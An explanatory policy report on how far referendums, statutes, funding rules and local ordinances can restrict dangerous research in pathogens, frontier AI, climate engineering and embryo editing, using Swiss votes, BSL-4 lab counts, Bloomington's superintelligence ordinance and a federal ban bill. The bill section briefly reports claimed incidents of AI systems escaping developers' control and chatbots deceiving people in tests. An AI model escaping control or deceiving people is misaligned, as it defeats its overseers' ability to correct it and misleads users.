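# National votes and dangerous research: what domestic democratic control can reach, and the proposed alternatives

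## Dangerous research, where it is done and who can vote there

In this report, dangerous research means research that could cause mass harm through accident, misuse or success, including to people outside the country where it is done. For example, an altered virus might escape from containment, or an AI system might help a small group build a weapon. Democracies can restrict such research in several ways. Voters may decide on a law or proposal in a referendum, a national legislature may pass an act, a city council may pass an ordinance, and an agency that answers to elected officials may write a rule. These are all forms of domestic democratic control. Each belongs to a jurisdiction, which is the territory, people and conduct over which one government may make and enforce law.

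The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, has banned superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), but the companies best known for pursuing it are headquartered elsewhere, chiefly in California and China. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, concedes in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* that the city cannot enforce it for now. He hopes hundreds of other cities will pass the same ban and push lawmakers at higher levels of government to act.

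If voters in one place decide that a line of research should stop, their decision may not affect research in places where they have no vote, or where nobody has one. Doubts about such votes often rest on the claim that much dangerous research takes place where the public cannot vote on it. That claim is partly right, but how far depends on the field and on what "cannot vote" means.

### Four fields of research

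Pathogen research is the study of organisms that cause disease. The disputed part is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The contested experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. *Risky Science and Public Consent*, a podcast from the science magazine Undark, says this research is done in the hope of stopping the next pandemic but risks starting it. A virus that passed easily between people would not stay in one country.

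Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort its dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and a loss of human control over the systems. People can copy a model or use it over the internet, so living far from its developer gives little protection.

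Climate engineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by changing the atmosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. A small outdoor experiment might affect nobody, but a misjudged full-scale programme could disrupt ecosystems and harvests on several continents, whichever government ordered it.

Human embryo and genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm. An error could harm the child and pass to that child's descendants. Of the four fields, this one fits the definition of dangerous research least well, because mass harm would require many edited births over a long time.

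Pathogen research has a long record of accidents. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. Eight were fatal, and procedural errors caused 69.3 per cent. They also describe six escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China in 2003 and 2004. Reporting is not mandatory in most places, so the true number of accidents is probably higher. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* models contagion between countries as a network, and finds that the policies of the best-connected countries, and of those with the riskiest laboratories, have the largest effects on other states. A country's own voters would therefore suffer only part of the harm from a lax rule.

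### Three meanings of "no public vote"

The phrase can mean, to begin with, that the research takes place in a state without competitive elections. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates every country's political system from the judgements of several thousand experts. Its four categories, as Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, define them, are these:

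- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or fairness in the vote.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections.
- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, along with civil liberties and equality before the law.

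At the end of 2025 they counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74 per cent of the world's people lived in the autocracies. On this scale China is a closed autocracy, and India and Russia are electoral autocracies.

Electoral autocracies make this first meaning ambiguous. Our World in Data's *Political regime*, which uses the same scale, notes that citizens of an electoral autocracy have the right to choose their chief executive and legislature in multiparty elections. An Indian party could campaign on closing a laboratory, and could win. Taken strictly, "no competitive elections" covers only the closed autocracies, home to 28 per cent of humanity, but readers who doubt that a vote means much when the government pressures the press will count electoral autocracies too. The ratings are also uncertain near the boundaries, and Nord and colleagues put the number of autocracies between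 84 and 105.

In democracies, being able to vote can also mean voting directly on a policy. Americans elect a president and a Congress, but the United States has no national referendum, so Americans have never voted directly on a federal research policy. Many states and cities hold votes on particular laws. Germany and Japan also have no national referendum on ordinary legislation. Switzerland is the best-known exception, since its citizens can force a national vote by collecting signatures.

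Federal research rules can be far removed from American voters. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, traces the oversight of enhanced pathogens. A White House office wrote a new policy in 2024. According to health department officials, a presidential order of May 2025 then kept it from taking effect. The order demanded a replacement within 120 days, but none had appeared by February 2026. Congress voted on none of these steps. Nord and colleagues report a wider shift away from legislative control. They reclassified the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy for 2025, after their measure of legislative constraints on the executive lost a third of its value in one year, while their measures of elections held steady. If they are right, Americans still choose their legislators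 freely, but those legislators have less control over the executive branch that funds and supervises research.

The third meaning covers private or secret work on which nobody consults voters. A company does not have to ask the public before it trains a larger AI model, and a defence ministry has reasons not to ask about its own research. The federal policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens covers only federally funded research, so it does not apply to privately funded laboratories. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, complains more broadly on Undark's podcast that scientists themselves mostly decide whether risky research goes ahead, even where governments pay for it.

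These meanings overlap, so the shares calculated for each will not add up to 100 per cent. An AI company in San Francisco falls under both the second and the third, and a military laboratory in China falls under both the first and the third.

### Where the research takes place

The best counts are of maximum-containment laboratories, which operate at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest of four levels of protection. This level is for agents that pose a high risk of spreading through the air and may cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or treatment exists. The rooms are airtight, filters clean the exhaust air, and in most of these laboratories staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

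King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* lists 69 such laboratories in 27 countries, counting Taiwan as a country. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. GAO, using the same project's online map, reported in February 2026 that 19 countries and Taiwan had operating BSL-4 laboratories and that four more countries were planning or building one. The table below lists the host countries from the 2023 report, which has the fuller breakdown, alongside V-Dem's ratings. The last column is the simple average of the scores King's College London gave each country for its laws and other binding measures on laboratory safety, security and misuse, and for its part in international agreements on them.

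| Political system, end of 2025 (V-Dem) | Countries with a BSL-4 laboratory operating, planned or under construction, early 2023 | New laboratories planned or under construction | Average score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 11: Australia, Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan | 3 | 31 |
| Electoral democracy | 5: Brazil, Canada, South Africa, United Kingdom, United States | 5 | 35 |
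| Electoral autocracy | 8: Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon, Hungary, India, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Russia, Singapore | 8 | 19 |
| Closed autocracy | 3: Belarus, China, Saudi Arabia | 2 | 20 |

Sixteen of the 27 host countries are democracies and eleven are autocracies, three of them closed autocracies. Laboratories already operating are even more concentrated in democracies. Of these 51 laboratories, 16 were in the United States, Canada and Australia, and 24 were in Europe, where the only host countries rated as autocracies are Hungary, Russia and Belarus. The premise that this research happens mainly beyond the reach of voters therefore looks weak for the laboratories of 2023.

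It looks stronger for the laboratories that were planned or under construction, since ten of the 18 were in autocracies. Only two of those ten were in closed autocracies, though, and four were in India. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy, but anyone who considers that too harsh and counts it as a democracy would get six of 18. Some of the planned laboratories may also never be built.

BSL-4 laboratories are an imperfect stand-in for the research people worry about most. Much of their work is diagnosis or the development of vaccines and treatments, and researchers have also carried out gain-of-function experiments at a lower level that laboratories call BSL-3+, meaning level 3 with extra precautions. King's College London located 57 laboratories that describe themselves this way, 40 of them in Europe and North America. The United States had 28 of the 106 laboratories of both kinds in operation,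 more than any other country. Its share seems to be larger still at ordinary level 3, where Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 laboratories in 149 countries, 47 per cent of them American. On this evidence, more high-containment pathogen research takes place in the United States, a democracy without a national referendum, than in all the closed autocracies combined, although the number of laboratories is a poor guide to how many dangerous experiments each one performs.

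Private ownership matters little at BSL-4, because only two of the 66 laboratories whose owners King's College London could identify were private. Governments ran 41 for public health, universities ran ten, and 13 were primarily defence laboratories. Military secrecy may therefore bring roughly a fifth of the 66 under the third meaning.

Frontier AI is almost the reverse case. A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable systems, and a group of Chinese companies trails them. The large data centres needed for training are mostly in the same two countries. Private firms decide for themselves to do nearly all of this work, so it falls under the third meaning. The American part also falls under the second meaning, and the Chinese part also falls under the first. Very little of it happens in countries where citizens could call a binding national vote on it.

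The United States and China also spend the most on research and development overall, but this is a poor guide to where dangerous research is done, because most of that money pays for work that poses no danger of this kind. Climate engineering and embryo editing are even harder to locate. Releasing a small quantity of particles from a balloon or editing an embryo in a well-equipped fertility laboratory does not require a facility as rare as a BSL-4 suite or a giant data centre, so either could take place under almost any political system.

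### What the counts miss

No comprehensive international registry of high-containment laboratories exists, and published totals differ widely. Garbuglia and colleagues compare three: 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, 69 in 27 countries according to King's College London, and 43 according to the World Health Organization. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions and from whether a count includes unfinished buildings. Counts differ even for open countries. In 2008 the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, some of them unconfirmed or unfinished, while GAO reported five.

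At level 3, the figures depend heavily on method. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, searched the scientific literature for papers that described work at this level. According to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, the search found such laboratories in 57 countries, while Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 149 countries. A search of publications misses any laboratory that does not publish, and military laboratories have the least reason to. It also finds laboratories more easily in open countries. American funders, for example, often require scientists to publish their findings and describe their methods, which may exaggerate the country's share.

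Governments could fill some of these gaps themselves. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, are supposed to submit a yearly declaration about relevant laboratories and activities. Of the 27 countries in the table, King's College London found that nine publish their declarations, 16 submit them but keep them from the public, and two submit none. The declarations do not have to cover BSL-3+ laboratories.

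The table therefore probably understates military and undeclared work, especially in closed states, where journalists and opposition legislators cannot investigate it. The size of the undercount is unknown. The 13 known defence laboratories are a minimum, and we cannot use them to estimate how many facilities exist that governments deny having. AI presents a similar problem, since a company can train and use a model internally for months before anyone outside learns of it.

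### Making a law and enforcing it

Where the public can vote, it can choose the people who make law, but the law must still be enforced in laboratories. A government can pass a law with a majority and a signature. To enforce it, the government needs to know that a laboratory exists, understand what goes on inside, and have officials with the power to enter and inspect it. It must also be able to stop violations through closure, fines or prison.

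According to GAO, American safety rules range from advice to enforceable law. The safety manual that US laboratories most often follow is only advice. The federal policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens has more force, but it covers only federally funded research. The regulations on select agents, a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins that includes the Ebola virus, are backed by legal penalties and inspections. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* points out that many experiments with level-3 pathogens still fall outside the main federal programmes, so some of the laboratories involved are not registered with the government.

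The scores in the table measure law on paper, and King's College London warns against reading them as a measure of compliance. They correlate with political system to some extent. The seven highest-scoring countries are all democracies and the five lowest are all autocracies, though wealth may explain as much of that as elections do. The pattern does not hold among the countries in between, where China scores 33, ahead of Germany at 32 and Switzerland at 24.

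Binding rules do not guarantee safe practice. China's rules on pathogen laboratories, in force since 2004, imposed legal responsibility for breaches, but they did not prevent an outbreak in Lanzhou in 2019. A vaccine plant there used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria spread through the air, infecting staff at a nearby veterinary research institute and people in the surrounding district. By the end of November 2020 the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases. Democracies have had similar failures. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged waste pipe at a high-containment site in Britain and started an outbreak.

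Some countries have no law to enforce. Dual-use research, which includes much gain-of-function research, is work done for peaceful purposes whose results someone could use to cause harm. Only one of the 27 countries had national legislation for overseeing it in 2023. Sixteen of the 27 are democracies, so at least 15 democracies had no such law, even though their voters had the means to get one through their legislatures. This seems to count against treating the absence of elections abroad as the main obstacle.

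Bloomington's council, by contrast, has made a law without the means to enforce it. Rollo told Indiana Public Media that a fine of $2,500 a day would not matter to a company like OpenAI, but he defends the ordinance as a statement of what the city prohibits and as possible grounds for residents to seek a court order.

Borders limit a country's power to enforce its laws more than its power to make them. A legislature may, within limits, pass extraterritorial laws, which apply to conduct outside the country. But the country's police and inspectors may not act in another state without that state's consent. For example, Congress could make it a crime for an American virologist to take part in a certain experiment in Kazakhstan, but American officers could arrest her only once she came home, or once Kazakhstan or another country she passed through agreed to hand her over.

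## How votes and legislatures restrict research at home

A democracy can restrict research within its borders through a national referendum, a statute, a condition on public funding, or a local ordinance or permit. All four have stopped or changed some research. They tend to fail because they cover too few laboratories or because nobody can tell whether a laboratory is complying.

### National referendums

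Switzerland has the most extensive record of national votes on science. Citizens can force a national vote on an amendment to the federal constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. The amendment passes if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons (the country's member states) accept it. Citizens can also force a vote on an act that parliament has passed by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and a simple majority of voters decides the outcome.

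An initiative can forbid almost anything, including a whole method of research. The federal government and parliament must then write the detailed law and enforce it, so even a successful initiative depends on officials who may have campaigned against it.

| Date | Proposal | Result | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 1992 | Constitutional article on reproductive medicine and gene technology | Accepted, 73.8 per cent yes | Banned changes to the genes of human eggs, sperm and embryos |
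| 7 June 1998 | Gene Protection Initiative | Rejected, 33.3 per cent yes | Would have banned genetically modified animals, including laboratory mice |
| 28 November 2004 | Stem Cell Research Act | Accepted, 66.4 per cent yes | Allowed research on stem cells from surplus embryos, within limits |
| 27 November 2005 | Five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops and farm animals | Accepted, 55.7 per cent yes | None, because research was exempt |
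| 13 February 2022 | Initiative to ban experiments on animals and humans | Rejected, 20.9 per cent yes | Would have ended most biomedical research |

Switzerland's Gene Protection Initiative of 1998 would have banned the production and sale of genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Modified mice were by then a standard tool of medical research, so the ban would have affected far more than farming. The government, the drug companies and most universities opposed it, and scientists marched in protest. One of their main arguments was that research and its jobs would leave Switzerland. Nobody can know whether that would have happened, but the prospect helped to defeat the initiative, which two-thirds of voters and every canton rejected. The initiative still had some effect, since parliament tightened the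 rules on gene technology in the years that followed.

In 2004 voters approved an act of parliament that let researchers take stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment, up to the seventh day of development and with the couple's consent. The act forbade anyone to create embryos for research. Opponents, including anti-abortion groups and left-wing critics of biotechnology, had collected enough signatures to force the vote.

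The 2005 moratorium is the only one of the five results that went against the government's advice. It banned genetically modified crops and animals from Swiss farming for five years, and parliament has repeatedly extended it, most recently to the end of 2030. The ban covered only commercial farming, so scientists with a federal permit could still run field trials, and a team grew modified wheat near Zurich during the moratorium. The vote therefore stopped commercial use but not research, although people sometimes cite it as proof that a public can halt a technology.

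The 2022 initiative was the most ambitious. Besides banning experiments on animals and people, it would have banned the import of new products developed through such experiments. Its drafters had seen that a purely domestic ban would send the work abroad and bring the results back as imports. The import ban meant that voters had much more to lose, because it would have cut off their access to new medicines. No party in parliament supported the initiative.

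The 1992 vote shows that a referendum can ban a line of research, though parliament wrote that article as an alternative to a citizens' initiative. In these five cases, voters approved only those restrictions on laboratory work that parliament had already drawn up. The process was also slow. The organisers of the Gene Protection Initiative handed in their signatures in 1993 and waited more than four years for the vote, which would be a long time in a field such as AI.

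Elsewhere, national votes on research are rare and can fail for procedural reasons. In June 2005 Italians voted on whether to repeal parts of a law, including its ban on embryo research. Only about a quarter of the electorate voted. Italian law requires half for a valid result, so the ban stayed.

### Statutes and licences

Most binding limits on research come from statutes. A government or a group of legislators introduces a bill, and the legislature can forbid a practice, require a licence for it, or leave the details to an agency. Courts and inspectors enforce the resulting rules.

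Britain's law on human embryos is an example of a legislature restricting research well. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed limits in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Under the act, keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days is a crime that can be punished with prison. All other embryo research needs a licence from a dedicated regulator, which inspects the laboratories. The regulator can approve new techniques without a new vote in Parliament. In 2016 it allowed a London laboratory to edit the genes of embryos for research, though the law still barred anyone from using such an embryo to start a pregnancy.

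A statute restricts only the research that its definitions cover. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and it is doubtful whether the British act's definition of an embryo covers them. Legislatures also often fail to pass any statute at all. Almost no country has a law on dual-use research, for example.

### Conditions on public money

A legislature or an executive agency can also refuse to pay for certain experiments. This is usually easier than banning them, since nobody has a right to a grant and the funding agency can withdraw the money. The European Union's research programme excludes projects that aim to make heritable changes to human genes. The United States has used funding rules to restrict both stem cell and gain-of-function research.

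Such a condition binds only those who want the money, so in AI it would have almost no effect.

When privately funded research needs an official's approval, a legislature can still block it by refusing to fund the approval. Since December 2015, Congress has used the annual budget to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would create a pregnancy from a genetically modified embryo. No company may run such a trial without the agency's consent, so the provision has worked as a national ban, though Congress has to renew it every year.

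### Local ordinances and permits

Towns and cities have narrower powers, usually granted by a state or national government. A councillor, a mayor or a residents' petition can start the process. The city can then use its authority over public health, building and land, or its position as a landlord.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used its health powers in 1976. Scientists had recently learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that needed moderately strict containment, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and in July the city council asked both universities to halt the riskier experiments for three months. They complied, and the council later extended the pause.

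Meanwhile the city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its members were residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. They met for more than 100 hours over several months, questioned scientists on both sides and visited laboratories. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under safeguards stricter than the federal ones, and the council wrote those safeguards into law the following month.

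The federal guidelines of 1976 applied only to researchers with federal grants, and Congress had not extended them further. Cambridge, a city of about 100,000 people, passed an ordinance that applied them to everyone doing such work there, including private companies. The ordinance also required extra monitoring, created a city committee to oversee the laboratories, and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. But the city had unusual advantages: the laboratories were within its boundaries, they could not easily move, and an inspector could see what they were doing.

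Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay, stopped an experiment in 2024. Researchers led by the University of Washington had begun spraying fine sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They were studying marine cloud brightening, a proposed form of climate engineering in which ships would spray salt into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. The test was far too small to affect the weather. City officials, who said nobody had notified them, halted the work in May on the ground that it broke the museum's lease. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk, but the council voted unanimously in June to refuse permission.

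Alameda's power came from owning the pier, so its decision applied to only one ship, and the researchers remained free to look for another site. Higher levels of government can also override local rules, as happened with a voter-approved ban on genetically modified crops in Maui, Hawaii.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans cast the largest set of AI-related votes so far. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports the final count by Ballotpedia, an organisation that tracks American elections. Voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

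The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gave a different count, reporting from incomplete early results that at least 33 municipalities had voted to keep data centres out. Its headline claim that all ten states voted to ban them is wrong. Of the 27 measures that passed, only five were full bans, 12 were partial bans, and three, all in Maine, were six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

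Janesville, Wisconsin, shows how a few thousand signatures in a small city can bring about such a vote. Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026) describes a petition by a residents' group, No Janesville Data Center, against a proposed $8 billion project. The group needed signatures equal to 15 per cent of the city's votes in the last election for governor, and the clerk certified 3,927. Voters then passed the measure, so the project will need their approval if it costs more than $450 million.

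These votes are weak evidence of what Americans think of AI research. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes them mainly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The measures support this explanation. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, the most common type was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, and others dealt with the size of buildings and the loss of farmland. The New Republic reports that a ban in Kansas applies to centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. None of these rules depends on what the computers are used for, so they apply equally to a centre that trains AI systems and one that stores photographs.

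The votes could still slow frontier AI, since its largest training runs need far more than 25 megawatts. But a company refused in one county can build in the next or rent space in an existing data centre. National Law Review notes that state law often protects projects that already have permits, and that existing centres may become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. That would favour the companies with the most computing power, which also do the research that worries people.

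Elected officials can block local limits too. The Minneapolis council voted to confine data centres to downtown and to require council approval for each one. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the plan, and CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026) reports that the council failed to override him on 20 November, a day before the city's moratorium was due to end.

### Bloomington's superintelligence ordinance

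Bloomington's Ordinance 2026-29 is aimed at AI itself. Its author, Rollo, had proposed a resolution in 2023 calling for a moratorium on general AI, but he withdrew it after Indiana University weighed in, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. In June 2026 the Bloomington Common Council voted 9–0 to pass a similar nonbinding resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* reports that it opposed research on artificial general intelligence until developers could align it safely with human well-being.

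The council passed the ordinance, which carries legal penalties, on 4 November by seven votes to none, with two members absent. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) quotes a clause that forbids people and companies to distribute a superintelligence in the city or deploy it on the premises of residents and businesses. The clause does not mention research or training. The council opposed research only in a separate text that has no legal force. RedState, a conservative site that ridicules the measure, points out that a company could keep every server outside Indiana and still break the law if someone in Bloomington opened its app.

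WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes the ordinance as a temporary measure to fill the gap left by the state and Congress. The text leaves enforcement entirely to the city's discretion, so the city could impose civil penalties, refer a case to the county prosecutor, or do nothing.

Accounts of the repeal terms conflict. According to RedState, the ban can lapse if Indiana passes a suitable state law. Otherwise, ending it would require scientists to agree with 99.9999 per cent certainty that the technology is safe, and more than 95 per cent of registered voters to approve. Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed the 95 per cent vote and fines for ordinary users before passing the ordinance. The local station's account is more credible because it describes specific amendments. It is unclear whether the certainty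 test survived. No real technology could pass it, so if it did survive, only a state law or an ordinary repeal by a later council would end the ban.

The ordinance is unenforceable for now, as Rollo admits, partly because experts disagree about when a system would count as superintelligent. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told Indiana Public Media that AI may already be superintelligent. He compared the ordinance to a law banning any drug that is "too strong" without defining a limit.

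Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. In Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, she acknowledges the risks of AI but asks how the city would identify a violation and what authority it has. She was especially troubled that enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity. She also feared for the local technology economy, according to Askins (2026) in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. Rollo had tried to answer that last concern the evening before by telling the council that the ban covered nothing local firms or the university were using.

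The ordinance is therefore not in force. The council could first vote to override the veto at its meeting of 2 December, and an override takes six of its nine votes. Seven members had supported the ban, so its backers could lose one supporter and still override the veto. Rollo, however, told Askins he hoped to work out a version the mayor could sign.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

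A national statute could reach the developers that Bloomington cannot. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and published it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. It also cites promises to pause that, in the sponsors' view, the companies did not keep.

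The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules and can review models. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

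The bill's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the first test as exceeding human ability. On that reading, a system that only matched humans would be legal, while the sponsors' summary would make it illegal. Bloomington's ordinance is narrower still, applying only to systems that vastly outperform any human and improve themselves.

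According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Chatbots can already deceive people in tests, so a broad reading of the ban could outlaw products that millions use. How much it covered would depend on the final wording and the department's rules.

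A ban on abilities is hard to apply to research because a regulator cannot measure a system's abilities before it exists. The pause instead uses a threshold for computing power. Landes reports that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company can estimate this total in advance from the number of chips it plans to use, their speed and the length of the training run, and an inspector can check it. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above the threshold, so the pause would stop the training of far more than a few record-breaking systems. The threshold will also become less reliable, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation.

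Under the bill, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the Sanders and Casar summary compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", as the summary calls it, presumably meaning forced dissolution. Unlike Bloomington's fines, these penalties would matter to OpenAI. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, since a domestic ban would not apply to foreign developers.

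Polls suggest the idea is popular. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the survey came almost a year before the bill, so it could not test support for the bill's prison terms or new federal department. People who like a principle in a poll often like it less once opponents have explained the costs, as happened with several Swiss initiatives.

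The November elections improved the bill's chances of a hearing. The Los Angeles Times had said the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers, according to Landes, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona promptly called for a pause and a permanent ban. Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027.

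The bill still looks unlikely to become law before 2029. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and President Trump has resisted federal controls on AI and describes its development as a race with China. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats are not united behind a ban either. Roll Call quotes Representative Ro Khanna of California asking for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, a much smaller request. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors without endorsing their bill and called for a "more measured approach". A narrower law on inspections or licences seems more plausible than a full ban.

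### Expertise and the freedom of research

Many scientists object that the public knows too little to decide such questions. Few voters can judge how likely a modified virus is to escape, or what a training run will produce. The Alameda case gives this objection some support, since the council refused an experiment its own consultants had found harmless. Cate similarly criticizes Bloomington, arguing that a council is likely to cause confusion if it cannot define what it is banning.

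Defenders of public control reply that experts should judge how large a risk is and how to reduce it, but that whether the people exposed should accept it in return for the expected benefits is a question of values, on which a virologist has no special authority. The Cambridge board took this position in 1977, when it concluded that the pursuit of knowledge does not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to bear it. Scientists also have careers and funding at stake, so their estimates are not always impartial.

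Cambridge is the best evidence that lay people can make good decisions about restricting research. The board mastered a technical subject, and its conclusions satisfied neither those who wanted a ban nor those who wanted no local rules. But its members had months to listen and ask questions, unlike voters in a referendum, so the case is stronger evidence for citizens' panels than for referendums. The Swiss results are more ambiguous. Voters rejected the two most sweeping bans and accepted narrower limits, which looks like good judgement, though they may simply have followed the government's recommendations.

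A second objection is that restricting research by vote violates freedom of research, which the constitutions of Germany and Switzerland expressly protect. Proponents of this view argue that a majority has no more right to forbid an experiment than to forbid a book, and that majorities have often feared ideas that turned out to be true or useful. The usual answer is that the freedom to ask a question and publish the result does not include a freedom to endanger others during the research. Hardly anyone thinks freedom of research exempts chemists from fire regulations or doctors from asking patients for their consent. Swiss voters saw no contradiction in keeping the constitutional guarantee and banning the genetic modification of embryos.

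That answer works best where the danger comes from the experiment itself, as with a virus that might escape. It works less well where the danger lies in the knowledge, such as a published method for making a pathogen more transmissible, because the state then has to restrict what scientists may tell each other. AI falls between the two. A regulator can license the training of a model, but the finished model is a file that anyone can copy. A vague ban could also deter harmless work on smaller systems. This is an argument for precise thresholds and licences over broad prohibitions, whether a legislature writes the rules or voters approve them directly.

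## When higher law overrides a vote

Most governments are subject to some higher law, which can override a vote even in the place that held it. A county is subject to the law of its state and its country. A country may have signed treaties that create a common market, limit trade barriers or protect foreign investors. The higher law can cancel the result of a vote, or let it stand but require the government to pay compensation.

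Only one of the four court and treaty cases below, from Maui County, Hawaii, involved a direct restriction on research. The others concern the use of a technology to grow and sell crops or to generate electricity, but a restriction on research could conflict with the same kinds of law.

### Maui's ban on genetically modified crops

Crops grow all year in Hawaii, which makes it a good place to test new ones. Monsanto and another seed company, Agrigenetics, ran field trials of genetically modified plants in Maui County. On 4 November 2014, the county's voters narrowly approved a citizens' initiative that banned growing or testing such plants, although opponents had spent nearly $8 million campaigning against it. The ordinance was labeled a moratorium but had no end date. It exempted certain academic research, so the ban on testing applied mainly to companies, which faced fines of up to $50,000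 a day.

The ban never took effect. The seed companies and local farm groups sued the county nine days after the vote. The county, whose mayor and council had opposed the initiative, agreed not to enforce it during the case. The initiative's supporters had to defend it themselves. Campaigning for a law does not give anyone the right to defend it in federal court. But some of the supporters were organic farmers who claimed that pollen and pesticides from the trials threatened their business, and the judges accepted that as a sufficient stake.

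The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016) on the basis of pre-emption, the rule by which the law of a higher level of government cancels that of a lower one. A statute can pre-empt local law expressly, through a clause to that effect, or by implication, if the two laws conflict or if the higher one covers the subject so fully that it leaves no room for local rules. The three judges found pre-emption of both kinds.

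The express preemption came from the federal Plant Protection Act. Once the US Department of Agriculture has issued rules to stop a plant pest from spreading, the act bars states and counties from regulating the pest's movement between states for the same purpose. The department treated nearly all new modified plants as pests, because developers usually make them with a bacterium on its pest list. The act's definition of movement includes release into the environment, so it covered open-air trials. Maui's voters were worried about contamination and pesticides, which the federal rules don't address, but that made no difference. Federal law therefore cancelled the part of the ban that restricted research.

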